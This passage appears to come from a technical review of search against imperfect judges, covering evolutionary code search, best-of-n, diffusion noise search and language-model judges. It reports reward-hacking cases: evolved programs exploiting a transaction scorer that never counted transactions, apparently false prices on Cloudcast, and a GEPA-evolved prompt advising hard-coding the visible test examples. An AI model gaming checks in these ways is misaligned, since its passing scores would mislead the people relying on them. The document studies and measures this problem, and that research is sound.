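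A lead of a few per cent can still matter. In circle packing, EvoX's best total radius was 2.6360, matching the best published results to four decimal places. A result 4% lower would be about 2.53, far from a record.

Oved and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison favours sampling. It stops when the pool of 8,000 samples runs out, at 28 to 48 million tokens, but one evolutionary strategy used an average of 194 million tokens per run across 40 seeds on one task. The comparison so far covers about the first fifth of those runs, when evolution's scores were still rising and sampling's had nearly levelled off. The last doubling of samples improved sampling's best score by less than 1.5% on four tasks and by 3.6% on Cloudcast. The researchers therefore treat evolution's reported leads as lower bounds.

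The results also depend on the language model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, evolution led by 1% to 7% on circle packing and by 17% to 26% on Heilbronn, much as before. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on the three systems tasks, it led by 6% to 59% at equal tokens. That lead averaged 30%, compared with 2% for GPT-5 mini on the same nine pairs. A finding such as "evolution doesn't help on Cloudcast" is therefore true for one model but not the other.

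Random sampling also did well in *Random Baselines for Simple Code Problems are Competitive with Code Evolution*. Gideoni, Tang and colleagues tried it on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, and it matched AlphaEvolve on two and matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. They suggest that some of the credit belongs to the people who formulated the problems in a way that made them easy to search.

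### Seeds against iterations

The September study found no single best way to divide a budget between seeds and iterations. With about 800 proposals on PRISM, EvoX did best with 4 seeds of 196 iterations, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 seeds of 22 iterations. The ranking of strategies also changed with the number of seeds. On Heilbronn, AdaEvolve had the highest expected score with one seed, but EvoX did with forty. The audit found no flaw in that task's scorer, so this reversal is probably real, though EvoX's final lead was under 1%.

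Exploits distorted some of the findings on the systems tasks. AdaEvolve ranked first on transaction scheduling even with a single seed, because the two exploits raised its average. Without them, its average of about 3,900 would have put it last, behind EvoX at 4,255 and OpenEvolve at 4,229. The study also concluded that AdaEvolve needs only 40 iterations on this task and that further iterations are wasted. The October paper suggests a simpler explanation, that the search found the exploit early and no later program could beat it.

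The same problem probably affects Cloudcast, where EvoX went from last place with one seed to first with forty. Its winning September score corresponds to a transfer cost of about 550, compared with 626 for the best human-designed method. The two studies appear to use the same runs, so this winner was probably the program with false prices. After the audit, EvoX and AdaEvolve lead sampling by the same amount at equal tokens.

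Oved and colleagues disclosed the transaction exploit in September and kept it in their results to keep the scores comparable with earlier work. They argue that finding it strengthens the case for running many seeds, since a study with one or three would probably have missed the flaw in the benchmark. This benefit depends on someone inspecting the winner, because a team that only reads the scores would adopt the exploit.

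Neither study varied the judge's error, since every search on a given task used the same scorer. The results therefore do not show whether many short searches or a few long ones accumulate more error under an equally flawed judge. In the transaction case, extra seeds gave more chances to discover the exploit, and extra iterations let it spread within a seed. Measuring the two effects separately would require running the same searches twice, once with the original scorer and once with one that counts the transactions.

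## Iterated search under learned image and text judges

Once someone noticed that the transaction scorer never counted transactions, one extra check fixed it. A trained model's errors are harder to fix because no single line of code causes them. If a model that rates pictures has learned to overrate stylized ones, variants of a stylized picture inherit both the style and the extra points.

### Choosing the starting noise for a picture

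A diffusion model makes a picture from a grid of random numbers, the starting noise, which it cleans up in a series of small steps. If the steps add no further randomness, the same noise and the same prompt always give the same picture. Extra steps stop helping after a few dozen, so Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, spent the extra computing on finding better noise instead. (The version in the proceedings of CVPR, a computer-vision conference, has the title *Scaling Inference Time Compute for Diffusion Models*.)

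Two of their methods match the two kinds of search compared so far:

- Random search draws n starting noises, makes a picture from each and keeps the one with the highest score. This is best-of-n.
- Zero-order search begins with one random noise and samples N others at a fixed distance from it. It makes and scores their pictures, moves to the noise with the highest score and repeats. This works like an archive that holds one candidate.

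A "zero-order" method uses only scores, not gradients. Following the judge's gradient took about three times as much compute per step and gave no clear advantage. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Evolutionary Algorithms* (2025) also found that these two simple methods can compete with methods that need access to the generator's internals.

### Higher scores and less variety

In the first experiments, a generator called SiT-XL made pictures of the object classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The judge was an image classifier built on a pretrained model, either CLIP or DINO, and its score for the intended class was the picture's score.

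Ma and colleagues measured the results on sets of 50,000 pictures. The Inception Score is high when a different classifier recognizes each picture confidently and the set covers many classes. FID, short for Fréchet inception distance, compares the generated set with real photographs, and lower is better. It fits a normal distribution to the image features of each set and measures how far apart the two distributions are. With a single feature it reduces to

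$$\text{FID} = (\mu_{\text{real}}-\mu_{\text{gen}})^2 + (\sigma_{\text{real}}-\sigma_{\text{gen}})^2$$

so a set can do badly because its average is wrong or because its pictures are too alike.

Suppose the one feature is how clearly a picture shows its object, and the judge measures it perfectly. Real photographs have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while the generator's pictures have mean −1 and the same spread. If every picture in the set is the winner of its own best-of-n, the results are:

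| Candidates per picture | Mean of the winners | Standard deviation | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | −0.44 | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 1.51 | 0.43 | 2.60 |

The judge's score rises all the way down the table, but FID is best at four candidates.

Random search showed the same pattern as the number of candidates per picture rose from 2 to 256. The Inception Score kept improving, while FID improved at first and then got sharply worse. Precision (roughly the share of generated pictures that resemble real ones) went up, while recall (roughly the share of real pictures that the generated set covers) went down. The individual pictures were therefore still getting better, but the set was losing variety, which the researchers consider the main reason FID got worse.

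They call the judge a "verifier" and this problem "verifier hacking", by analogy with reward hacking in reinforcement learning. The term covers two problems. First, a judge that scores one picture at a time cannot measure variety, so selecting with even a perfect one would make the set more uniform. This might do a lot of harm if the user wants 50,000 pictures to train another model, but none if the user wants a single good picture of a dog. Second, the judge overrates particular pictures, which does harm even when the user wants only one.

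A judge that scores the whole set can avoid the loss of variety. When images were selected to bring the set's running statistics as close as possible to ImageNet's, FID improved substantially with more search. This was only a demonstration, because the search directly optimized FID, the final measure.

### Random search overfits sooner

Zero-order search reduced the FID problem while still raising the Inception Score. It starts each picture from its own random noise and takes small steps that keep it near that noise, so the pictures stay different from one another. Random search can pick noise from anywhere, and the noise it selects clusters in the regions the judge scores highest. A single round of selection overfitted sooner than many rounds did, which is evidence against a general rule that iteration makes judge error worse.

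The advantage depends on step size. Of the three sizes Ma and colleagues tried, the smallest gave slightly worse results for the same amount of computation. The largest gave the best Inception Score, but FID began to rise once the total passed about 1,000 runs of the generator's network. That total covers only about 15 candidates at 50 runs each, plus 250 runs for the final picture. Enlarging the neighbourhood N made little difference, and four neighbours per round seemed to be enough.

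Weaker optimization may partly explain why zero-order search exploits the judge less than random search does. On the text prompts described next, zero-order search raised each single judge's own score by less than random search did with the same compute.

The breeder's equation gives a rough idea of how small the steps were. Each search in those tests made 96 candidate pictures per prompt. Random search picks the best of all 96, which is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Zero-order search with two neighbours runs for 48 rounds and gains 0.56τ standard deviations in each, or about 27τ in total, where τ is how much neighbours vary compared with independent pictures. With one of the judges, zero-order search achieved 87% of random search's gain in score, which would put τ at about 0.08. This estimate assumes normally distributed scores and the same amount of variation in every round.

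These searches were also short compared with searches that use program archives. Best-of-96 sampling makes any given picture at most 96 times as likely to appear as it is in a single draw. Zero-order search has no such limit, and with thousands of rounds it could reach noise that random draws would almost never find. The experiments do not show what would happen to the pictures after that many rounds.

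### Scores from outside the search

For text prompts, Ma and colleagues used a larger generator, FLUX.1-dev, and three judges trained on different data. The Aesthetic Score predicts how people would rate a picture's looks, without using the prompt. CLIPScore measures how well the picture matches the prompt. ImageReward predicts which picture people would prefer overall. A fourth judge ranked the candidates on all three scores and averaged the ranks.

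The independent grader was a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, which took no part in the search. It rated each picture from 0 to 100 on five aspects, including originality and accuracy to the prompt. The table shows results on DrawBench, a set of 200 prompts. Without search, the pictures scored 5.79 on Aesthetic Score, 0.71 on CLIPScore, 0.97 on ImageReward and 84.29 with the independent grader.

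| Judge that steered the search | Its own score, random | Its own score, zero-order | Independent grader, random | Independent grader, zero-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 6.38 | 6.33 | 86.04 | 85.90 |
| CLIPScore | 0.82 | 0.81 | 86.15 | 85.48 |
| ImageReward | 1.58 | 1.50 | 87.09 | 86.22 |
| Average rank on all three | – | – | 88.18 | 87.25 |

Random search scored higher than zero-order search with the independent grader under all four judges, so in this range its stronger selection produced better pictures overall. Some of the differences are tiny, and the 0.14 difference under the Aesthetic Score could easily be chance, since there was only one picture per prompt. Zero-order search also did not gain more grader points per point of judge score. With ImageReward, it gained 3.6, compared with 4.6 for random search.

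The independent scores also kept rising with more candidates. With random search and the combined judge, the grader's average rose from 84.29 to 85.17 with 4 candidates, 86.42 with 16 and 88.08 with 64. Most of the gain was in originality, emotional effect and accuracy to the prompt, while visual quality and internal consistency hardly changed. The grader is also a model, so it may share some of the judges' biases, and originality is hard for anyone to rate.

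Searching with a narrow judge still worsened qualities that the judge didn't measure. Search with the Aesthetic Score lowered the average CLIPScore from 0.71 to 0.69, and search with CLIPScore lowered the average Aesthetic Score from 5.79 to 5.68. The decline was clearer on T2I-CompBench, which tests whether a picture gets details such as colours, textures and the number of objects right. Selecting the best of 64 pictures by Aesthetic Score lowered five of the six measures, including texture, which fell from 62.9% to 58.3%. If the drop is more than chance, prettier pictures must have followed the prompt less well on average. Selecting with ImageReward instead raised the texture score to 73.6%.

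The combined judge was the best of the four on DrawBench, but ImageReward alone beat it on every T2I-CompBench measure. Adding the Aesthetic Score helped when the evaluation included appearance and hurt when it covered only accuracy. An ensemble of judges can therefore be worse than its best member if another member scores a quality that the evaluation doesn't measure.

### Scores built from yes-or-no requirements

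Many tasks have no benchmark for checking a judge. *Evolution without an Oracle* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MADE, a search method for tasks without an objective score that a program can compute. MADE's only source of fitness is a language model.

One agent first splits the user's request into requirements that a judge can answer with yes or no. For a chart, it might ask whether the chart is a scatter plot and whether it has a title. The judge, GPT-4o, marks each requirement as met (1) or not met (0), and a candidate's fitness is the average of the k marks:

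$$g(v) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i$$

Specific questions are meant to leave less room for a model's answer to vary than a general one like "Is this chart good?" The judge also writes feedback on each candidate, and a smaller model, GPT-4.1 nano, uses that feedback to revise the candidate.

The searches were short, with at most 13 candidates per task. Each had a population of four and ran for three rounds, with the best half as parents and the best candidate copied unchanged into the next round. In the table, the starting point for DevAI is the best of the first four programs, and for the other benchmarks it is a single attempt by a model.

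| Benchmark | Measure | Starting point | After evolution | Who gave the final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGen (reasoning, planning and similar skills) | Average score, 1–5 | 4.28 | 4.90 | The judge agent |
| MatPlotBench (charts) | Average score, 0–100 | 46.20 | 59.85 | The judge agent |
| InfoBench, hard set (complex instructions) | All constraints met | 72% | 95% | Not stated |
| DevAI (software projects) | Requirements met | 48.5% | 61.9% | Not stated |
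| DevAI | Whole task solved | 3.6% | 1.8% | Not stated |

On BigGen and MatPlotBench, the same judge agent guided the search and graded the results. The final grade differed somewhat from the fitness that the search optimized, since on MatPlotBench it measured similarity to a reference chart. But if GPT-4o overrates a certain style of answer, it could reward that style in both roles. Zhao and colleagues name no independent scorer for the other two benchmarks, so none of the gains has a clearly independent check.

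The familiar bias towards longer answers does not explain the higher pass rate on InfoBench, because the evolved answers were slightly shorter than the originals. On the hard set, they were 1,987 characters long, compared with 2,025.

The DevAI results went in the opposite direction. The percentages are consistent with the number of fully solved tasks falling from two to one out of 55, which is far too small a change to show that evolution did harm. But this drop could not have happened within the same runs if the final scorer always agreed with the judge that steered the search, because the search copies its best program unchanged and one with fewer marks cannot replace a program with full marks. Either the scorer and the judge used different requirements, or one of them gave the same program different marks on different occasions.

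The fitness formula averages over requirements, so it also favours partial success. A project that meets five of its six requirements gets 83%, even if it can't run without the sixth. The paper's headline result is that MADE improved on the strongest rival system, GPT-Pilot, by more than 50%. GPT-Pilot met 39.9% of the requirements, and about two fifths of MADE's 22-point lead was already there in the first four programs, before any evolution. GPT-Pilot also solved three tasks completely, more than MADE did before or after evolution.

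Zhao and colleagues tested the judge's consistency by having it score the same charts repeatedly. In one test they increased the randomness of its answers, and in the other they added noise to the images or rescaled them. The intraclass correlation, the share of score variance that comes from real differences between charts, was 0.895 with the extra randomness and 0.933 with the altered images. Averaging repeated scores raised both to almost 0.99. The reported p-values imply that each test used only about 15 charts.

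These tests show that the judge's scores vary little when it rescores the same output, but rescoring cannot reveal a consistent bias. Splitting a task into requirements doesn't remove such a bias either, because the judge can still answer a narrow question wrongly every time, and the list may leave out something that matters.

The judge's mistakes can enter the population through its written feedback as well as its scores. When the researchers removed the feedback and passed on only the scores, the MatPlotBench result dropped from 59.85 to 54.30, so the feedback helps. But it also tells the model directly what the judge would score highly. In ordinary evolution, a change that exploits the judge must arise by chance before selection can favour it, while here the feedback can prompt the model to make it.

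### Duels instead of scores

A model's scores are often hard to compare, because an 8 for one answer may mean the same as a 7 for another. *DUEL-EVOLVE* (Karlekar, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead asks the model only which of two candidates is better. The same language model writes and judges the candidates, and the search has no access to correct answers.

Each comparison, or duel, is unreliable, so the method combines them with a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning wins and losses into ratings. Candidate i has a hidden rating θ_i, and it beats candidate j with probability

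$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}$$

Equal ratings give a 50% chance, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. The Bayesian version starts every rating from a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation σ₀, then updates all the ratings after each batch of duels. It also tracks how uncertain each rating is. Near the best estimate, a rating's variance is approximately

$$\sigma_i^2 \approx \frac{1}{\dfrac{1}{\sigma_0^2}+\sum p\,(1-p)}$$

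where the sum runs over the candidate's duels and p is its estimated chance of winning each one. An even duel adds ¼ to the sum, and a duel with a 95% favourite adds only about 0.05. Close contests are therefore the most informative.

Take σ₀ = 1 and two new candidates that meet once. The winner's rating becomes about +0.34 and the loser's −0.34, each with a standard deviation of 0.90, so one lucky win barely counts. After twelve even duels the standard deviation is down to 0.5. Unlike a stored best score, a lucky rating can also come back down after later duels. (The approximation treats each rating separately and ignores the uncertainty in the opponents' ratings, so it is somewhat overconfident.)

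The search uses this uncertainty to choose duels and parents. For duels, it draws one random value from each candidate's estimated range and pairs the candidates with the highest draws. This technique, called Thompson sampling, gives most duels to candidates that could still be the best. The search also uses it to choose some parents, and adds new candidates whose ratings are still uncertain. A candidate gets no more duels or children if even an optimistic estimate of its rating is below a cautious estimate of the best candidate's rating.

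Karlekar and colleagues also deal with position bias, the tendency of language models to favour whichever answer comes first or second. They run each duel twice with the order swapped and discard it unless the same candidate wins both times. If d is the difference in ratings and c is a constant bonus for coming first, the odds that i wins both duels, compared with j winning both, are

$$e^{d+c}\cdot e^{d-c} = e^{2d}$$

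The bonus cancels completely if the two answers are independent. But the method discards half of the duels between equal candidates even when there is no position bias, and 61% of them when c = 1.

### A preference that every duel shares

Duels also cancel any error that affects both candidates equally. A judge that is too harsh on everyone still picks the right winner. An error that depends on the candidate's own features does not cancel. Write each rating as true quality plus a bonus, θ = q + b, where b might reward a confident tone. The chance that i wins then depends on

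$$(q_i - q_j) + (b_i - b_j)$$

and nothing in the duels separates the two differences. Suppose answer A has quality 0 and a bonus of 1 for confidence, while the more hesitant answer B has quality 0.5 and no bonus. A wins 62% of the duels. A handful of duels might leave B ahead by luck, but after several hundred the model will be almost certain that A is better.

The Bayesian uncertainty measures how precisely the search has estimated the judge's preferences, and it shrinks towards zero even when those preferences are wrong. Swapping the order of the answers cannot help, because A is confident in both positions. The judge also shares its training with the model that wrote the answers, so it may accept that model's characteristic mistakes as correct. Karlekar and colleagues acknowledge that the method will amplify such systematic biases and expect the problem to be worse in open-ended writing.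 They suggest using several models as judges or calibrating against labelled examples.

### Results against answer keys and hidden tests

Unlike MADE, Duel-Evolve measures its results independently of the judge that steers the search. The first test ran Gemma 3, a small model with 4 billion parameters, on 150 multiple-choice mathematics questions from MathBench and used the answer key for the final score. Accuracy rose from 57% to 90% in the first ten generations and reached 94% by generation 64, at least 20 percentage points above the next-best method.

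The search then ran to generation 150 and still ended at 94%. At 12 new candidates per generation, it produced about 1,000 more candidates for each question with no net loss of accuracy. Any bias the judge had toward wrong answers was too weak to undo the gains. Mathematics is a favourable case, though, because a convincing argument for a wrong option usually contains an error that a careful reader can find.

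The second test used 99 programming problems from LiveCodeBench and a 27-billion-parameter version of the same model. A program counted as correct only if it passed every hidden test. Duel-Evolve solved 37.4% of the problems after 200 generations, over 12 percentage points more than either of two other iterative methods. Its judge also received each program's results on one to four public tests, which gave it some outside evidence of correctness.

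One of those rivals, GEPA, evolves the model's instructions instead of its answers. Its final prompt for the programming problems contained the advice that it is often best to hard-code the results for the provided examples and then attempt a general solution. A program written this way can pass the visible tests without solving the problem. Duel-Evolve's prompts forbid hard-coding.

The other baseline, Feedback Descent, keeps one answer and replaces it when the judge prefers a new one. It has no ratings or measure of uncertainty, but comparing it with Duel-Evolve doesn't isolate the effect of the Bayesian model, because Duel-Evolve also generated many more candidates. Both methods ran for the same number of rounds, but Feedback Descent generates one new candidate per round, while Duel-Evolve generates 12 on the mathematics questions and up to 40 on the programming problems.

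The most relevant baseline is best-of-n with the same pairwise judge and rating model. On MathBench it did no better than prompting with a few worked examples. On LiveCodeBench it beat both rival iterative methods, though it still trailed Duel-Evolve. The higher randomness setting for the programming problems probably helped by making the samples more varied. Karlekar and colleagues do not state n for this baseline; Duel-Evolve generated about 1,800 candidates per mathematics question and up to 8,000 per programming problem. No baseline chose its parents at random, so some of Duel-Evolve's gain may come from letting the model revise several earlier drafts at once, regardless of which drafts the judge preferred.

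## How to compare an archive with best-of-n on equal terms

An archive and a best-of-n run can use the same budget but select with very different intensity. The right scale for comparing them depends on whether a team wants to know which search needs a smaller budget or which one amplifies judge error more.

### Candidates, tokens and computation

Comparing searches at an equal number of candidates gives both the same number of judge runs, so it is the natural scale when judging uses most of the resources. *Janus* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that checking one of AlphaEvolve's matrix-multiplication results takes about 0.7 milliseconds, while testing a fast-charging plan on physical battery cells takes about four days. When a test takes four days, the tokens used to write a candidate hardly matter.

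In *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs*, Xing, He and colleagues (2026) divided a budget of up to 512 model calls into T generations of N children each, with the best program so far as the only parent. When T = 1, this is best-of-N. They used three geometry problems with exact scores, so a higher score was a real gain. On circle packing with 128 calls to an 8-billion-parameter model, the best split scored 0.119 higher than best-of-N, on a scale where 1 is the best published result. The researchers picked that split after seeing the results, which favours the archive. Many splits did about equally well on circle packing, but a problem about the distances between 16 points required a balance between the number of generations and the number of children per generation.

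For a given model in these experiments, the computation per call differed by less than 15% between splits. In the searches that Oved and colleagues logged, an archive's candidate used about six times as many tokens as an independent sample. Counting tokens corrects for that difference, but it treats a prompt token that the server has already processed like a new one. Xing and colleagues' measure of computation leaves such cached tokens out:

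$$\text{operations per call} = 2P\,(\text{prompt} - \text{cached} + \text{output})$$

Here P is the number of active model parameters, and the other terms are token counts. Counting tokens can therefore overestimate the computation an archive uses when its prompts repeat a lot of text.

All these scales measure the resources a search uses. A search that picked its parents at random would use about as many candidates and tokens as one that selected strictly, but only strict selection accumulates judge error over generations.

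### KL divergence over generations

KL divergence measures how far selection has moved the distribution of results, and its single-round formula extends to a simple archive. In this archive, each generation consists of m children of one parent, and the child with the highest score becomes the next parent. We compare the resulting line of winners, x₁, …, x_g, with an unselected lineage, where the model writes one child per generation and that child becomes the next parent.

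The probability of a whole lineage is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Let p(x_t | x_{t−1}) be the chance that the model writes x_t as an edit of x_{t−1}, and let p_m be the chance that x_t wins among m such edits. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_{t=1}^{g} E\!\left[\ln \frac{p_m(x_t \mid x_{t-1})}{p(x_t \mid x_{t-1})}\right] = g\left(\ln m - \frac{m-1}{m}\right)$$

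Each term is the divergence of one round of best-of-m. This divergence is the same for every parent if no two children are identical or have tied scores. Ten generations of 100 children give 36.2 nats, compared with 5.9 nats for one round of 1,000.

Beirami and colleagues prove that the same sum is an upper bound for blockwise best-of-n, in which a language model writes several versions of the next block of text, keeps the best one and continues from there. The finished text contains every winning block, whereas a finished program doesn't record its ancestors. Because many lineages can end in the same program, the sum is also only an upper bound for the final candidate.

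The bound can be close, as when each edit adds an independent, normally distributed amount to the score and nothing else about a program matters. The final candidate's divergence is then about 32 nats. But the bound can be far off if the search converges on a fairly common outcome. If one in 1,000 lineages would end in a certain exploit without selection, a search that always ends there has a divergence of only ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats, however many generations it ran.

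Fresh noise widens the gap because the formula includes selection for lucky scores, and that luck is not part of the program. If the judge returned random numbers, the formula would still give 36.2 nats, but the distribution of programs would not change. In the scheduler example with only fresh noise, the normal model gives a true divergence of about 2.6 nats for the archive's lineage and 2.7 for best-of-1,000.

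Real archives also let the search choose any stored program as a parent. If the model sees only the parent's code and the winner is ten edits from the start, its lineage is one of at most C(1,000, 10) sets of ten candidates, because the order of their creation fixes their order in the lineage. The bound is then the logarithm of that number, about 54 nats.

The divergences of 36.2 nats for the archive and 5.9 for best-of-1,000 are measured from different starting points, so their ratio doesn't show how much more judge error the archive has. The best-of-n figure is the distance from a single draw, while the archive's is the distance from ten random edits in a row, which might well leave a broken program. If half of all edits break a program, keeping it intact through ten generations takes 10 ln 2 ≈ 6.9 nats of selection. That is more than the total for best-of-1,000, and none of it is judge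 error. In the scheduler example with inherited error, the archive's winner had 2.3 times the judge error of the best-of-1,000 winner, although the formula gives it six times the divergence.

Limits on KL divergence do not carry over from one method to another either. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, use the summed bound to compare blockwise selection with other methods, and they focus on values below 10 nats because of signs of overfitting above that. By this bound, an archive with 100 children per generation passes 10 nats in its third generation. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) also uses the summed bound, because it finds no straightforward way to calculate the exact divergence, and its values run as high as 27.7 nats. These results support Gao and colleagues' advice not to compare different methods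 by KL divergence.

### Equivalent n

Equivalent n is the number of independent samples whose highest judge score would, on average, match the archive's final judge score. The ten-generation archive with small edits and no fresh noise reached a score 7.5 standard deviations above the mean of independent candidates. If scores are normally distributed, best-of-n would need about 10¹³ samples to match it.

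The number is so large because the archive selects after every edit, while a sample has to get everything right at once. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) illustrates this with a monkey typing a ten-character phrase at random on 27 keys. The monkey needs about 270 keystrokes on average if a perfect judge checks every character, but about 2 × 10¹⁴ attempts if the judge checks only complete phrases. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* finds a similar gap for sequences whose reward is the sum of the rewards for their symbols. The gains on real text are much smaller. Mudgal and colleagues' blockwise selection reached the same reward as ordinary best-of-n with up to ten times fewer samples.

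Equivalent n depends on how much edits vary, as well as on the number of generations and children per generation. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) point out in *BOND* that taking the best of N winners of best-of-N is the same as best-of-N². The winner of 100 draws falls below percentile u with probability u¹⁰⁰, and the best of 100 such winners with probability u¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Ten rounds of 100 would therefore amount to best-of-10²⁰ if all 100 competitors in each round were separate winners of the previous round, a condition Sessa and colleagues approximate by training the model to imitate winners. An archive's competitors are instead edits of a single winner, so its result depends on how much those edits vary. If they vary a tenth as much as independent programs instead of three tenths, ten generations reach only 2.5 standard deviations, and equivalent n drops from 10¹³ to 100.

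No experiment can check a figure like 10¹³, so it depends entirely on the assumed shape of the tail. If scores follow a normal distribution up to 3 standard deviations and then fall off exponentially at the normal curve's rate at that point, equivalent n drops to about a billion. The two shapes would be indistinguishable in a pool of 1,000 samples, because only one or two scores would lie above 3 standard deviations. Measuring the standard deviation 10% too low changes equivalent n by a factor of more than 100. If the judge has a maximum score that independent samples never reach, equivalent n may not exist.

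Equivalent n is useful for comparing token use when it falls within the size of the pool actually sampled. If an archive outscores all 8,000 samples, a team can say only that the archive's equivalent n is above 8,000. The sample count should include failures, because they use tokens too. On Cloudcast, the data-copying task, 38% of Oved and colleagues' independent samples returned an error and no score.

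Equivalent n also depends only on the judge's scores, so an archive that found a better scheduler can have the same equivalent n as one that found a way to drop jobs.

### Gold score at equal proxy score

To see which search picks up more judge error, a team can plot gold score against proxy score for both. For best-of-n, each point shows the winner's average proxy and gold scores at one value of n. For an archive, each point shows the two scores of the best program at one generation. The vertical gap between the curves shows how much more true quality one search delivers than the other at the same judge score. Gao and colleagues used this kind of plot for best-of-n and reinforcement learning. It doesn't depend on how much compute each candidate takes or where the search started.

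The team should run the judge again on each winner and plot the new score, because the stored score includes the luck that helped the program win. It should also save the winners of early generations. In the scheduler example with inherited error, best-of-1,000 reaches 3.62% in the simulator and the archive finishes at 5.76%, so their scores overlap only during the archive's first four or five generations.

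If the curves coincide, a given gain in judge score includes the same amount of error whichever method produced it. The archive then has more total error only because it reaches higher judge scores. A team could easily measure the curve with independent samples and apply it to an archive's early generations, but the curve wouldn't cover scores above the best sample's.

If the archive's curve is lower, iteration has picked up extra error. This happens when inherited error accounts for a larger share of the variance among edits than among independent programs. Suppose error makes up half of the variance among independent schedulers but 80% among edits, perhaps because most edits only tune settings to the simulator's historical days. At a simulator score of 3.62%, the best-of-n winner would recover 2.81% of capacity in reality and the archive's winner only 2.32%. If error made up only 20% of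 the variance among edits, the archive's winner would recover 3.30%, and its curve would be higher. That could happen if small edits stay among familiar programs that the judge scores accurately.

Averages can hide rare exploits like the two among AdaEvolve's seeds on transaction scheduling. Plotting every seed as its own line avoids the problem.

### Studies with part of the comparison

*The Little Scientist* (2026) comes closest to this plot. Its programs look for motifs, the short DNA patterns that proteins called transcription factors bind to. The proxy score came from a test with 15 synthetic factors, and the gold score came from a fuller benchmark with 53 factors. The best benchmark scores were almost equal: 0.874 for a program from an iterated loop, 0.877 for one from a bandit search, and 0.876 for the best of 197 programs each written in one attempt.

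Among the one-attempt programs, proxy and benchmark scores rose together up to about 0.87 and then stopped rising together. In one pool of 83, the benchmark score levelled off without falling. In another pool of 114, best-of-n got worse as n grew because the program with the highest proxy score did badly on the benchmark. That one program caused the whole decline, so the decline is weak evidence about how often this happens. Still, a proxy failed under a single round of selection on a task where iteration showed no clear disadvantage.

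*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) searched for reward functions to train other agents, and re-scoring the finalists reversed the order of two search methods. CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that keeps adjusting the distribution it samples from, found a candidate that scored 0.707, while the best from random search scored 0.610. Each method's three finalists were then re-scored with new random seeds, ten per task instead of three. All the CMA-ES scores fell, by 0.096 to 0.179, and all the random-search scores rose, leaving the winners at 0.596 for CMA-ES and 0.632 for random search. If CMA-ES had selected more strongly for lucky scores, that would explain the falls but not the rises. The paper notes that the new seeds may have suited the random-search candidates better.

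*EliteTable* (2026) compared later generations with the first. It evolved control programs for six simulated tasks, with ten searches per task, and tested the first and final winners of each search on the same 100 held-out episodes. On four tasks, including landing a spacecraft and driving a racing car, all ten searches improved. Scores on a fifth task were already at the maximum. On Acrobot, where the program swings up a two-part arm, six of the ten searches got worse, about what chance would produce if the later generations made no difference. Iteration helped on most tasks, but the study had no best-of-n run of the same size, so it cannot show whether one large round would have done as well.

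Searches against learned or simplified judges have had worse results. Liu and colleagues trained a proxy on variants close to a natural fluorescent protein, then searched more widely. Proxy scores rose to about 5.6 while measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9. In *Evolving Semantic Indexes for Generative Retrieval* (2026), the search evolved programs that assign the identifiers a language model uses to find documents. When the search could change only the objective, proxy recall rose from 52.1% to 53.8%, and recall with the target model ended at 84.5%. When it could change the whole pipeline, proxy recall rose to 62.9%, but target recall ended at 76.1%. All five evolved programs scored higher than the starting program on the proxy and lower on the target. Neither study included best-of-n, so independent samples with the same proxy scores might have done just as badly.

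*Structure-aware Reinforcement Learning for Protein Directed Evolution* (2026) includes an extreme version of a single round. The proteins varied at only four sites, so every variant could be scored with the proxy. The top-scoring variant had lower fitness, according to the benchmark's oracle, than the ones found by a reinforcement-learning search with the same proxy. Because the exhaustive winner has the highest possible proxy score, this comparison shows that maximizing the proxy went too far, but it doesn't show which search would be better at equal proxy scores.

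### An experiment with known judge error

A decisive experiment needs a task where the researchers control the judge's error and can measure true quality. Transaction scheduling suits this, because anyone can generate new random workloads and count the transactions in a schedule. Four versions of the judge would separate the possible causes:

- an accurate judge that averages 1,000 workloads
- a judge with fresh noise that draws three new workloads for every scoring
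- a judge with inherited error that uses the same three workloads throughout a seed
- a flawed judge that draws three new workloads but does not count the transactions

The fresh-noise judge and the inherited-error judge have the same error variance on programs written without any knowledge of the workloads, so any difference between their results must come from reusing the workloads. The gold judge would use 1,000 other workloads and count every transaction, and nobody would look at its scores until all searches had finished.

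The noise level alone can greatly affect the results. *The Resolution Hypothesis* reports an experiment in which averaging 16 validation runs per candidate, instead of using one, raised the mean final test score from 61.4% to 64.4% and the best evolved candidate's score from 64.8% to 72.7%. With single runs, an ordinary candidate sometimes scored as high as 80% by luck, and the search then stalled within four rounds.

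Each judge would guide searches of 200 candidates, split into one generation of 200, four of 50, or twenty of 10. The number of parents should also vary. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) shows that keeping w partial solutions raises the number of overrated rivals a search can tolerate from one to w, though this reduces overoptimization without eliminating it. A control that picks parents at random would separate the benefit of repeated editing from the effect of selection.

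Edit size needs its own comparison, for instance between prompts that ask for a small change and prompts that ask for a new method. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, followed 15 language models through evolutionary searches on eight tasks. The best optimizers made frequent small improvements close to earlier good solutions, and the average novelty of a model's candidates did not predict its final score. The same judge steered the search and gave these scores, so the study doesn't show whether small edits also pick up more inherited error.

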